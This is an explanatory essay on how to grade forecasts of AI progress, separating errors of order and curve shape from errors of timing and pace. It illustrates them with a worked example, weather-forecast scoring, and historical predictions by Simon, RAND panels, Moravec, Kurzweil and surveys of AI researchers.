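# Getting the shape right but the scale wrong in predictions of AI progress

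## What is the difference between a shape error and a scale error, and how is each measured?

A forecast of AI progress predicts what AI systems will be able to do and when. A forecaster makes a shape error by picking the wrong capabilities, putting the right ones in the wrong order, or drawing the wrong kind of curve. A forecaster makes a scale error by getting all of this right but misjudging how far along AI will be, so that the predicted systems arrive years earlier or later than predicted.

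Telling the two errors apart is useful because a reader can correct a scale error with a single adjustment. If someone's predictions always come true in half the stated time, the reader can halve the waiting times and keep using the predictions. No single adjustment can correct a shape error, such as predictions that come true in a jumbled order.

### What forecasters put numbers on

Most of the numbers come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, usually marked automatically, and a system's score is the share of tasks it gets right. Forecasters normally predict the score on a benchmark at a given date. For a milestone, which is a stated task such as beating the best human players at Go, they predict the date when an AI system will first do it.

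Scores stop at 100 per cent, which makes them awkward for tracking progress over many years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, proposed a measure that can keep rising for longer. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software, that take a person between about a second and about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 per cent. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes.

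Over those six years the horizon grew roughly exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor every year. The natural unit for such growth is the doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues estimated at 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240. Some writers prefer yearly factors. Doubling every seven months means growing by a factor of 2 to the power 12/7, or about 3.3, each year, which is the figure in *METR time horizons now 10x year*.

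Careful forecasters usually spread their probability over many values rather than commit to one. The usual summary is the median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. For a group, the median forecast is the middle answer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a large survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* forecasts the level of capability at a fixed date, rather than the date of a fixed level. Its median is a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

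Shape covers which capabilities rise, in what order, and along what form of curve. Scale covers how high capabilities are at a given date, how fast they rise, and when milestones arrive. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line. A forecaster who draws a straight line with the wrong slope has made a scale error, while one who draws a straight line where the real path bends has made a shape error. The shape error may take years to show, because the left half of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that fitting an S-curve to that half alone can give very different ceilings from very small differences in the data.

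### Forecasters P and Q

Errors in order are easier to catch. Suppose two forecasters, P and Q, predict how many years each of five milestones will take to arrive.

| Milestone | Actual wait (years) | P's forecast | Q's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 2 |

P puts the milestones in the right order but expects each one to take twice as long as it does. Q gives the five true waiting times but assigns them to the wrong milestones. At the end of any year, Q is therefore right about how many milestones have been passed but usually wrong about which ones.

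P's mistake is a wrong pace, which is one of three forms that a scale error can take. A convenient summary of it is the pace factor, the actual speed of progress divided by the predicted speed. For P it is 2. A forecaster of the opposite temperament, who expected everything in half the time it took, would have a pace factor of 0.5. (The same ratio can serve for grading a whole scenario, such as *AI 2027*.)

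A fixed delay is a different mistake. If P had said 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 years, every forecast would have been two years too late, and subtracting two from each would correct them. P's actual forecasts need to be halved instead. A fixed delay suggests that the forecaster missed something once, perhaps a system already close to release, while a wrong pace suggests a mistaken rate, which adds more error the longer the forecast runs.

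The third form is a wrong level at a given date. By the end of year 4, four milestones have passed, but P expected two. Most people encounter scale errors in this form, because graders tend to compare an old forecast with the world on some anniversary. They can't distinguish the other two forms from a single comparison, since the two-years-late forecaster also expected two milestones by the end of year 4. They need a second date to see the difference. By the end of year 6, all five milestones have arrived, while the late forecaster expected four and P expected three.

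A common way to compare P and Q is by mean absolute error, the average gap between forecast and outcome regardless of direction. P's gaps are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 years, an average of 3.2. Q's are 2, 4, 2, 0 and 4 years, an average of 2.4, so Q did better by this measure.

Rank correlation gives the opposite result. It measures, from −1 to 1, how well two orderings agree, whatever the distances between the items. The statistician Maurice Kendall's version is the number of pairs of milestones that the forecaster put in the right order, minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Five milestones make ten pairs. P has all ten right and scores 1. Q has four right and six wrong, and scores (4 − 6)/10, or −0.2.

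Five items have 120 possible orders, so a forecaster who ordered the milestones at random would match P's perfect score once in 120 tries, and would do as badly as Q, or worse, about 41 per cent of the time. P's ordering is therefore decent evidence of insight, even with only five items, while Q's is what one would expect from somebody with no idea of the order. But a rank correlation does not measure scale. A forecaster who predicted 100, 200, 300, 400 and 600 years would also score a perfect 1. It also penalises swapping two milestones that arrive a week apart as much as swapping two that arrive a decade apart, which is harsh when several milestones arrive close together.

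### Splitting one error into two

The mean absolute error combines shape and scale errors, and the rank correlation does not measure scale. A third calculation measures the two errors separately. It starts with *d*, the base-2 logarithm of the predicted waiting time divided by the actual one, for each milestone. A *d* of 1 means the forecaster expected the wait to be twice as long as it was, −1 means half as long, and 0 means the prediction was exactly right.

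Unlike percentage errors, the logarithms of these ratios are the same size for forecasts that are too high or too low by the same factor. A forecast of two years for something that took one is 100 per cent too high, and a forecast of one year for something that took two is only 50 per cent too low, although both are off by a factor of two. In base-2 logarithms, the errors are +1 and −1. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a survey of error measures, also says that measures of this family balance the effects of forecasting too high and too low.

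Now let *m* be the average of the *d*'s, and write each *d* as *m* + *e*, where *e* is whatever is left over for that milestone. Squaring gives

*d*² = *m*² + 2*me* + *e*²

Average this over all the milestones. The leftovers sum to zero, because *m* is the average, so the middle term drops out:

mean of *d*² = *m*² + mean of *e*²

The mean squared log error measures the total error. It equals the squared mean of the log errors plus their variance. The squared mean measures the scale error, which all the forecasts share, and the variance measures the shape error, which differs from one milestone to the next.

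For P, every *d* is 1, so the mean is also 1 and the total splits into 1 + 0, a pure scale error. For Q, the *d*'s are 1.58, 1.58, −1.58, 0 and −1.58. Their mean is zero, so the total splits into 0 + 2.0, a pure shape error.

The split also explains why P is repairable. Multiplying all of a forecaster's waiting times by some factor adds the same constant to every *d*, which moves the mean without changing the variance. P's pace factor (2 to the power *m*) is 2, so multiplying its waiting times by one half removes the whole error. Q's mean is already zero, so any factor other than 1 makes the total larger. In plain years, a factor can appear to help Q a little. Dividing Q's numbers by three lowers the mean absolute error from 2.4 to about 2.1, because milestones 1 and 2 become exactly right. But it also has milestone 5 arriving after eight months, when it took six years, and it leaves the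 order as scrambled as before.

So Q is the better forecaster in years, with an error of 2.4 against P's 3.2, and P is the better one in log-years, with an error of 1 against Q's 2.0. The ranking reverses because the same proportional mistake counts for more in years the further off the event is, while in logarithms it counts the same at any distance. P is wrong by a factor of two throughout, which is one year on the first milestone and six on the last. Squaring the years increases the imbalance, and the last milestone then accounts for 36 of P's 66 points. In logarithms, each of P's misses counts as one doubling. Q does worse there because four of its five forecasts are off by a factor of three, and a threefold miss on a one-year wait is a serious mistake even though it is only two years.

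Statisticians have found the same reversal elsewhere. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that, for several popular ways of scoring probability forecasts, transforming the forecast variable, for example by cubing it, can change which of two forecasters scores better. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, found this in real data. They took seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations, made between March 2021 and December 2022, and scored them on both raw counts and logarithms. The models' rankings on any single forecast mostly stayed the same, but their rankings by average score over many dates and countries shifted, because big countries and epidemic peaks had dominated the raw-count averages. The top model, an average of all the teams' forecasts, ranked first on both scales. Both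 scores in that study are proper scoring rules, formulas under which forecasters expect to do best by stating their true probabilities, so requiring a proper scoring rule does not determine which scale to use.

The choice of measure depends on its purpose. For someone who must decide in which year to have a safeguard ready, the harm depends on how many years off the forecast is, so Q's smaller average miss is a real advantage, provided that the safeguard does not depend on which milestone comes first. Someone who wants to know whether a forecaster understands what drives progress should use logarithms, and should look at the shape and scale errors separately before adding them.

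The split requires measuring time from the day of the forecast, since the ratio of 2030 to 2027 is meaningless. It also works badly for events that happen almost at once, because dividing by a waiting time near zero gives an enormous ratio. The usual fix is to add a small constant to both waiting times before taking logarithms. Bosse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the constant has little effect on values more than five times its size. For waits of one to six years, a constant of one month would therefore be fine, while a full year would be too large.

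A fixed delay also produces both scale and shape error. The forecaster who was two years late on everything gets a squared mean of 0.75 (the scale part) and a variance of 0.17 (the shape part). The order was perfect, but a two-year delay triples the first wait and adds only a third to the last, and this unevenness increases the variance. The variance therefore reflects wrong spacing as well as wrong order. Computing the rank correlation as well shows whether the order or the spacing is wrong.

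Milestones that have not arrived yet have no actual waiting time, but leaving them out makes anyone who predicted them too early look more accurate than they were. Halfway through year 5 of the example, milestone 5 has still not arrived. Q expected it after two years, so that forecast is already wrong by a factor of at least 2.25, and a grader can record that minimum error without knowing the final figure.

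### Level errors and timing errors on an exponential

P and Q predicted dates, but many forecasts predict levels instead. On an exponential curve, a level error (the model was half as good as predicted) and a timing error (the model came five months late) are the same error expressed in different units.

If a quantity multiplies by *g* every year and on some date stands at 1/*r* of its predicted value, it must grow by a further factor of *r* to reach that value, which takes log *r* / log *g* years. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power that developers use to train their largest models has grown 4.8 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a forecaster whose figure for the end of a year was double the true one (*r* = 2, *g* = 4.8) was 0.44 years early, or a little over five months. The result changes little across the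 range of 4 to 5 times a year that Epoch AI gives in *Training compute of frontier AI models*, falling from six months at the low end to just over five at the high end.

Kwa and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they say that their forecast would hold despite a tenfold error in the measurements. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at 207 days per doubling, a true horizon one tenth of the measured one would delay the forecast by about 23 months, which is tolerable for a claim about the next decade. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to reliability. The gap between tasks a model can do half the time and tasks it can do 80 per cent of the time is two doublings, though it looks larger, so tasks that are doable with 50 per cent success now should be doable with 80 per cent success in 14 months.

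The conversion holds only while growth continues at the assumed rate. If training compute slowed to doubling once a year, the same twofold shortfall would take 12 months to make up. Faster growth shortens the time that a given level error represents. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-estimated its trend on a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. At that rate, a tenfold level error represents 14 months.

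Under exponential growth, a fixed delay keeps reality below the forecast by a constant ratio, while a wrong pace makes the ratio widen over time. Bosse and colleagues prove for epidemics that the log error at a given date equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed, and the same rule applies to AI progress. Telling a fixed delay from a wrong pace therefore takes at least two grading dates.

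Scoring forecasts of exponential growth in raw units, without taking logarithms, favors people who guess low. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months, so that it reaches 16 after two years. A pessimist predicts one doubling a year and an optimist predicts three, so each misjudges the pace by one doubling a year. After two years, the pessimist has predicted 4 and the optimist 64. Their errors are 12 and 48 in raw units, but equal on a log scale, at two doublings each.

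### Near the top of a benchmark

These calculations work only if the measure has room to rise. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems get nearly everything right and further progress no longer shows in the score.

If every doubling of a system's ability doubles its odds of solving a task on a test, a system with even odds scores 50 per cent, and one twice as able scores 67. A system with odds of 32 to 1 scores 97.0 per cent, and one twice as able scores 98.5. A forecaster who overestimates ability by a factor of two therefore misses by 17 points in the middle of the scale but by only 1.5 near the top, where the forecast looks very accurate. The timing error disappears along with the level error, because once every new system scores 98 or 99, there are no later levels left to date wrongly. Errors of order disappear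 too. If systems are at the ceiling on both a mathematics test and a programming test, nobody can tell from the scores which ability is ahead.

When ability is inferred from scores, small flaws in the test cause large errors. On this imaginary test, two systems, one of which is twice as capable as the other, score only a point and a half apart, so a couple of faulty questions in a hundred would be enough to misjudge a system's ability by a factor of two.

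The time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but in practice it is limited by the longest tasks in METR's collection, and models have been approaching that limit. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original figures mostly took people eight hours or less. For the January 2026 update, METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. This lowered the top of the confidence interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 is still about five months of progress, and that is the uncertainty about an existing model, before any forecasting.

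Analysis choices also matter more for recent models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in one technical setting of the curve-fitting. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed older models' horizons less. An error that affects new models more than old ones changes the slope of the trend as well as its level. Kwa and colleagues had argued in 2025 that the slope was more reliable than any single model's level, because an easy or hard batch of tasks would move all the models up or down together. That holds for errors that all the models share, but the January update was a partial exception. With the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, and the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131.

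In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 hours, and most of the forecast's probability is also above 16 hours. METR could use these tasks to tell whether the forecast was much too high, but if it was too low, METR could hardly measure by how much.

### The storm in the wrong place

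Meteorologists ran into the problem of P and Q when their computer models became detailed enough to simulate individual storms. The traditional way to check a rain forecast is to divide the map into a grid and compare predicted with measured rain in each square. Suppose 10 millimetres of rain fall on one square and none fall elsewhere. One model predicted 10 millimetres on the next square, and another predicted no rain anywhere. The first model's squared error is 200, with 100 for the rain it missed and 100 for the rain it wrongly predicted, while the second model's is 100. The first model therefore scores twice as badly, even though it predicted a storm of the right strength only a few kilometres from the real one.

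This is the double penalty. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) traces the idea to a 2008 paper by Ebert and notes that a shift in time triggers it just as a shift in space does, so it applies to milestones too. Suppose we grade P and Q year by year, and count one mark against them for each milestone that came in a year they had not predicted for it, and one for each milestone that did not come in the year they had predicted. P gets ten marks, two for every milestone. Q gets eight, because Q was right about milestone 4. A third person who predicted that none of the milestones would ever happen gets five, one for each milestone that came.

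Square-by-square scoring also rewards smooth, blurred forecasts over sharp ones that are slightly displaced. A model that predicted 5 millimetres of rain on each of the two squares would score 50 and beat both the others, although no such light rain fell on either square. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026), which presents a machine-learning weather model for Switzerland with a one-kilometre grid, gives the same explanation.

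One response is to allow some tolerance and count forecast rain as correct if rain falls anywhere nearby. This helps only when the displacement is smaller than the tolerance, and a wrong pace produces displacements that keep growing. With a tolerance of two years, P gets two of the five milestones right and Q gets three, so P still scores lower even though its ordering is better.

*SAL* (Wernli, Paulat and colleagues, 2008) replaces the single score with three, for structure, amplitude and location. The method identifies the rain areas on each map as objects. Amplitude is the relative error in the total amount of rain over the region. Location measures how far the rain is from where it should be and how it is spread around the centre of the region. Structure compares the form of the rain areas. It is positive when the forecast areas are too large and flat, and negative when they are too small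 or too peaked. A model that forecast the right storm on the wrong square would score perfectly on structure and amplitude and have an error only in location.

These components correspond closely, but not exactly, to errors in AI forecasts. Amplitude matches a level error, which means predicting too much or too little progress overall. Location matches a timing error, which counts as a scale error. The order of the milestones stays the same if they all shift together, as P's do, but may change if each shifts by a different amount, as Q's do. Structure resembles the shape of the curve. Predicting a long, gentle rise when progress comes in a sudden jump is like predicting a rain area that is too wide and too flat.

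The Swiss model has a profile rather like Q's. In *Varda-single-1.0*, its amplitude component is near zero in both summer and winter, so it gets the seasonal amounts of rain about right. But the values of its structure component for the two seasons barely overlap, and the paper concludes that the model fails to capture how the rain is arranged. Checking only the totals would not have revealed this. The researchers could detect it because they had many forecasts from each season to compare with the rain that fell, whereas a forecaster of AI milestones is graded on a single sequence of events, which is usually still unfinished.

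## What did predictions made before deep learning get right?

The oldest forecasts of AI are the easiest to grade because most of the dates they gave have passed. The forecasts below all predate the rise of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which has dominated the field since about 2012.

### Chess in ten years

Four of the best-known predictions in AI come from a speech that Herbert Simon gave on 14 November 1957. Simon and Allen Newell, his partner on some of the first AI programs, published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would also discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer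 programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length the reasons Simon and Newell gave for their predictions. They and their colleague J. C. Shaw had already written a program that found proofs of theorems. Another machine played a fair game of checkers, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was composing music in the style of Palestrina's counterpoint.

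IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, 39 and a half years after the speech. The prediction was ten years, so the pace factor is about 0.25. The prediction about a theorem took almost exactly as long to come true. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) describes how a program called EQP ran for five weeks in 1996 and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. A strict grader might insist on a later date, since EQP only proved the conjecture, which a human, Herbert Robbins, had supplied.

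The other two predictions are harder to use as evidence. Simon said in the same speech that a competent judge had found ILLIAC's music aesthetically interesting, so a generous critic could have judged the music prediction already fulfilled. Psychologists still don't write most of their theories as programs.

Simon and Newell gave all four predictions the same deadline, so they did not predict an order. Their error on chess was one of scale, and the growth of computing power roughly explains why they were off by a factor of four. Moravec measures computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. The big machines of the late 1950s managed a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Deep Blue used special chips, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to examine as many positions. That increase is about 22 doublings. Moravec says that computers doubled in capacity every two years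 for the first decades after the war, so ten years would have given five doublings, a factor of 32. At that rate, 22 doublings take 44 years, which gives a date of about 2001.

Anyone who knew in 1957 how much computing chess would need could have predicted the date to within a few years. Simon and Newell bet on programs that would imitate human shortcuts and need far less brute-force search. Moravec thought this was a giant mistake. In an exchange with critics on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he wrote that Simon and Newell had hoped to get full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of human thought.

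### RAND asks the experts

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) put its predictions in order. They worked for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then answer again. Eighty-two people took part in six panels over four rounds. For each development, the experts gave the year by which they thought it had an even chance of happening.

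The automation panel predicted dates for 25 developments. Gordon and Helmer state only some of the median dates in their text, but they list the developments in order of median date. Air traffic control that tracks every aircraft is second, at 1974, and automatic decision-making by management is twelfth, at 1979, so the developments listed between them have medians from 1974 to 1979.

Many of the predictions are too vague to grade, but four have reasonably clear outcomes. The Lexis database opened for legal searches in 1973. Newspapers moved onto the web in the mid-1990s, when many of their readers already had a printer. Automatic translation became reliably grammatical around 2016, when Google adopted neural networks. No machine could do very well on a general IQ test given in plain English before the language models of the 2020s.

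| Item, with its place on the list | Panel's median | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Automated searching of legal information (9) | 1974–79 | 1973 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar (10) | 1974–79 | about 2016 |
| A machine scoring above 150 on standard IQ tests (18) | 1990 | 2020s |
| Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home (22) | 1990–2010 | about 1995 |

The panel put four of the six pairs in the right order, a rank correlation of 0.33. A random ordering would do at least that well three times in eight, so this is little evidence of insight. The dates are more informative. They were about right for the two items that involve storing, finding and sending text, but too early for the two that require a machine to understand text, by a factor of more than two for the IQ test and at least three for translation. The panel therefore got the shape wrong as well as the scale.

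*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), a short look back for RAND, counts automatic translation among the predictions that came true. It arrived about forty years later than the experts predicted. But they underestimated how fast the world's population would grow. They expected it to reach 8 billion by 2100, and Bauman notes that it had already reached 7.8 billion.

The IQ question also shows how a group can become more confident and less accurate. In the third round, the median answer was 1995, and a quarter of the answers were 2025 or later. Gordon and Helmer then clarified the wording and asked again. The median moved to 1990 and the upper quartile from 2025 to 2000, so the panel's answers converged but moved away from those that proved most accurate.

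Gordon and Helmer also found that the experts' disagreement grew in proportion to how far away they expected an event to be. If the median was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ran, on average, from two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. This is a good reason to score such forecasts by ratios rather than in years. The experts also gave dates by which they were 90 per cent sure an event would happen, and these were typically 1.8 times as far away as the dates by which they gave it a 50 per cent chance. For the IQ machine, the 90 per cent date would be about 2011, which was still too early.

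### Moravec's flood

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had an explanation for why some abilities took much longer than experts expected. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he wrote that the hardest tasks to automate were the ones people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was fairly easy to get a computer to match an adult at checkers or an intelligence test, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox.

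Part of his explanation is that people evolved to be good at what has long mattered for survival, and are poor at recent inventions such as arithmetic. The other part, which he gave in *Ripples and Puddles*, an essay for the website Edge, is that eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, and a program must weigh thousands or millions of hypotheses to make sense of even a snippet.

Moravec's 1998 paper turns the paradox into a forecast. He pictures human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Computing power is a flood slowly rising over this landscape. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048.

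Moravec's map is a weaker test than it looks, because computers could already do the tasks he placed lowest and had beaten Kasparov at chess when he drew it. Only his placement of the harder tasks was a prediction, and he did not say which of the hardest skills machines would master first. His record on those predictions is mixed. Machines mastered chess long before they could recognise everyday objects in photographs about as well as people, which took until the mid-2010s. Robots still have trouble with housework that a child can do, so movement and hand-eye coordination have remained hard for machines, as he expected.

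Social interaction and everyday reasoning did not arrive in the predicted order. Language models were holding fluent conversations with millions of people by the early 2020s, at least in writing, well before robots had capable hands. Programs could label photographs years before they could give sensible answers to ordinary questions. The popular version of Moravec's paradox, that perception is harder for machines than reasoning, therefore holds for chess and algebra but not for common sense. Moravec's own 1978 version was better because it counted common sense as hard for machines, along with seeing and hearing.

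Hans Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. He estimated that a robot vision program needs about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS) to do the work of a human retina, because it must perform a million detections ten times a second, at 100 instructions each. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS and predicted that home computers would reach this before 2030. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for home computers, at about $2,000, that performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. If each operation counts as one instruction, the card reached 100 million MIPS five years before his deadline.

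According to *Hans Moravec*, a wiki page that summarises an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and got the growth in processing power almost exactly right. Human-level AI did not arrive by then, so his error was in inferring its arrival from processing power. In 1998 he defended this inference by arguing that AI had hardly been tried on fast machines. Computers in general had become 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but tight budgets had kept most AI researchers on machines of about 1 MIPS throughout.

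### Kurzweil's grades

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made far more predictions with specific dates than anyone else discussed here. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he began studying technological change because he had noticed that technology businesses often fail because of bad timing. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and later decades, on the assumption that computing would keep growing exponentially.

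In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) had volunteers grade Kurzweil's 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine volunteers judged 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, judged 30 per cent true or weakly true and 57 per cent false or weakly false. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions as right on one occasion and 127 of 147 on another.

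Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. This time, only about 24 per cent of the grades were true or weakly true, and half were plain false. The volunteers were unanimous on five statements, all of which they graded false. All five were about virtual reality, including phone calls with three-dimensional images and fully convincing simulations of touch. The best-graded statement was that a human underclass would still exist.

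A fixed delay of ten years and a pace factor of 0.5 would both move Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 to 2019, but his predictions for 2019 would move to 2029 with the delay and to 2039 at half speed. The grades for 2009 already count against the fixed delay. A world ten years behind his schedule would have made no progress between 1999 and 2009, yet the volunteers passed a good share of his predictions for 2009.

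Neither explanation accounts for why some predictions held up better than others. A commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out in 2020 that Kurzweil's predictions about software had held up better than those about hardware and biology. Speech transcription and translation apps had recently become good enough to match what his book described, while there was no sign of computer chips made from carbon nanotubes. Two more predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, were false in 2019 but became true a few months later because of the pandemic, so they provide little evidence for or against his model of technology.

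Kurzweil's predictions about computing power ran late, as did his predictions about applications. He expected that by 2019 a computer costing a few thousand dollars would do 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate for the human brain. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critical post on the blog Future and Cosmos, compares this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and did 11 trillion, and concludes that he was too high by a factor of about 1,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since graphics cards of similar speed cost around $1,200, but several of them together would still have fallen short by a factor of about 300, or eight doublings. That is a delay of eight years at one doubling a year, the pace Moravec saw in the late 1990s, or sixteen years at one doubling every two years. Moravec's hardware date held up mainly because his figure for the brain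 was 200 times lower than Kurzweil's and he allowed eleven more years to reach it.

### Twenty years from now

Famous predictions may not be typical, because forecasters tend to become famous by being bold. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh closely examined five of them, including Kurzweil's book. For the earlier *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used a larger sample of 257 statements about the future of AI made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. They reduced each timeline to a single year and measured how far ahead that year was when the prediction was made.

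Over a third of the forecasts gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead. Forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern as newer ones. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced that result to a mistake in constructing and interpreting a spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction.

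If forecasters could tell that human-level AI was getting closer, their estimates of the time remaining should have shrunk over the decades. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1960 was wrong by a factor of at least 2.6 when the study came out in 2012, and people were still predicting twenty years. But the predictions came from different people, and nearly two-thirds of them gave some other estimate. They had also chosen to publish a date, which someone who expects AI in a hundred years has little reason to do. Volunteered predictions could therefore cluster around twenty years even if the whole field's views were changing. Surveys in which many researchers answer the same question are a better test of whether the predicted date keeps receding.

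## Did surveys of AI researchers get the order or the dates right?

Katja Grace, who found the spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala's study, leads the best-known surveys of AI researchers. Her project, AI Impacts, ran them with academic partners in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, the team wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading conferences, so the answers don't come only from people eager to predict a date.

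The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The 2022 survey covered the same conferences and got 738 replies. In 2023 the team added four more venues, offered $50 for taking part, and got 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) found that researchers from the new venues gave much the same answers as those from the old ones, so the surveys are reasonably comparable.

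In 2016 the researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. A милestone counted as reached when the task became feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to. The later surveys included all 32, even those that machines had already reached, and the 2023 survey added seven. Each person gave dates for only a few milestones, and some of the 2016 medians are based on as few as 24 people.

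The team asked for dates in two ways. Half the researchers said how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent (fixed probabilities). The other half gave the chance that the milestone would arrive within a set number of years, such as 10, 20 and 50 (fixed years). To produce the official forecasts, the team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

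### Multiplying every date

Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, graded the 2016 milestones as of February 2023, using the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question. Although six and a half years had passed, he compared what AI had publicly done with the forecasts for five and a half years, because a task counts as feasible a year before a laboratory finishes it. He estimated that the panel had expected AI to reach about 9 of the 32 milestones in that time, and judged that it had reached 10.

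Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and giving every milestone a 50 per cent chance scores 0.25. The panel scored 0.21. He then multiplied all the panel's waiting times by the same factor and scored them again.

| Change to every waiting time | Brier score |
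|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

This tests scale directly because it changes only the forecast's pace. If the panel had shared P's fault, the shorter waits would have scored better. No change of pace he tried improved the score, so the panel's pace factor for these milestones was close to 1.

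The test is coarse because Levermore used the highest of the three stated probabilities whose date had passed, rather than a full probability curve for each milestone. The panel gave StarCraft an even chance at five years, so it counts as 50 per cent at five and a half. Multiplying the forecast times by 1.2 moves the even chance to six years, which drops StarCraft to 10 per cent. Several other milestones also had medians of about five years and drop with it. Some of the difference between 0.21 and 0.25 therefore comes from where the panel's round numbers happened to fall.

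### The right number of milestones, but which ones?

Like Q, a panel can get the total number of milestones reached right while misjudging most of the individual milestones, because the expected total is the sum of the probabilities, regardless of which milestone each one belongs to.

By Levermore's method, the 2016 panel gave seven milestones a 50 per cent chance of arriving by early 2023. Three had arrived by then, including answering simple factual questions. The four that had not were beating the best StarCraft players, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. Six other milestones arrived although the panel had given them only about a 10 per cent chance, among them writing simple Python code, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. Language and code came sooner than the panel expected and games and robots came later, but the total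 number of milestones reached was almost exactly as forecast.

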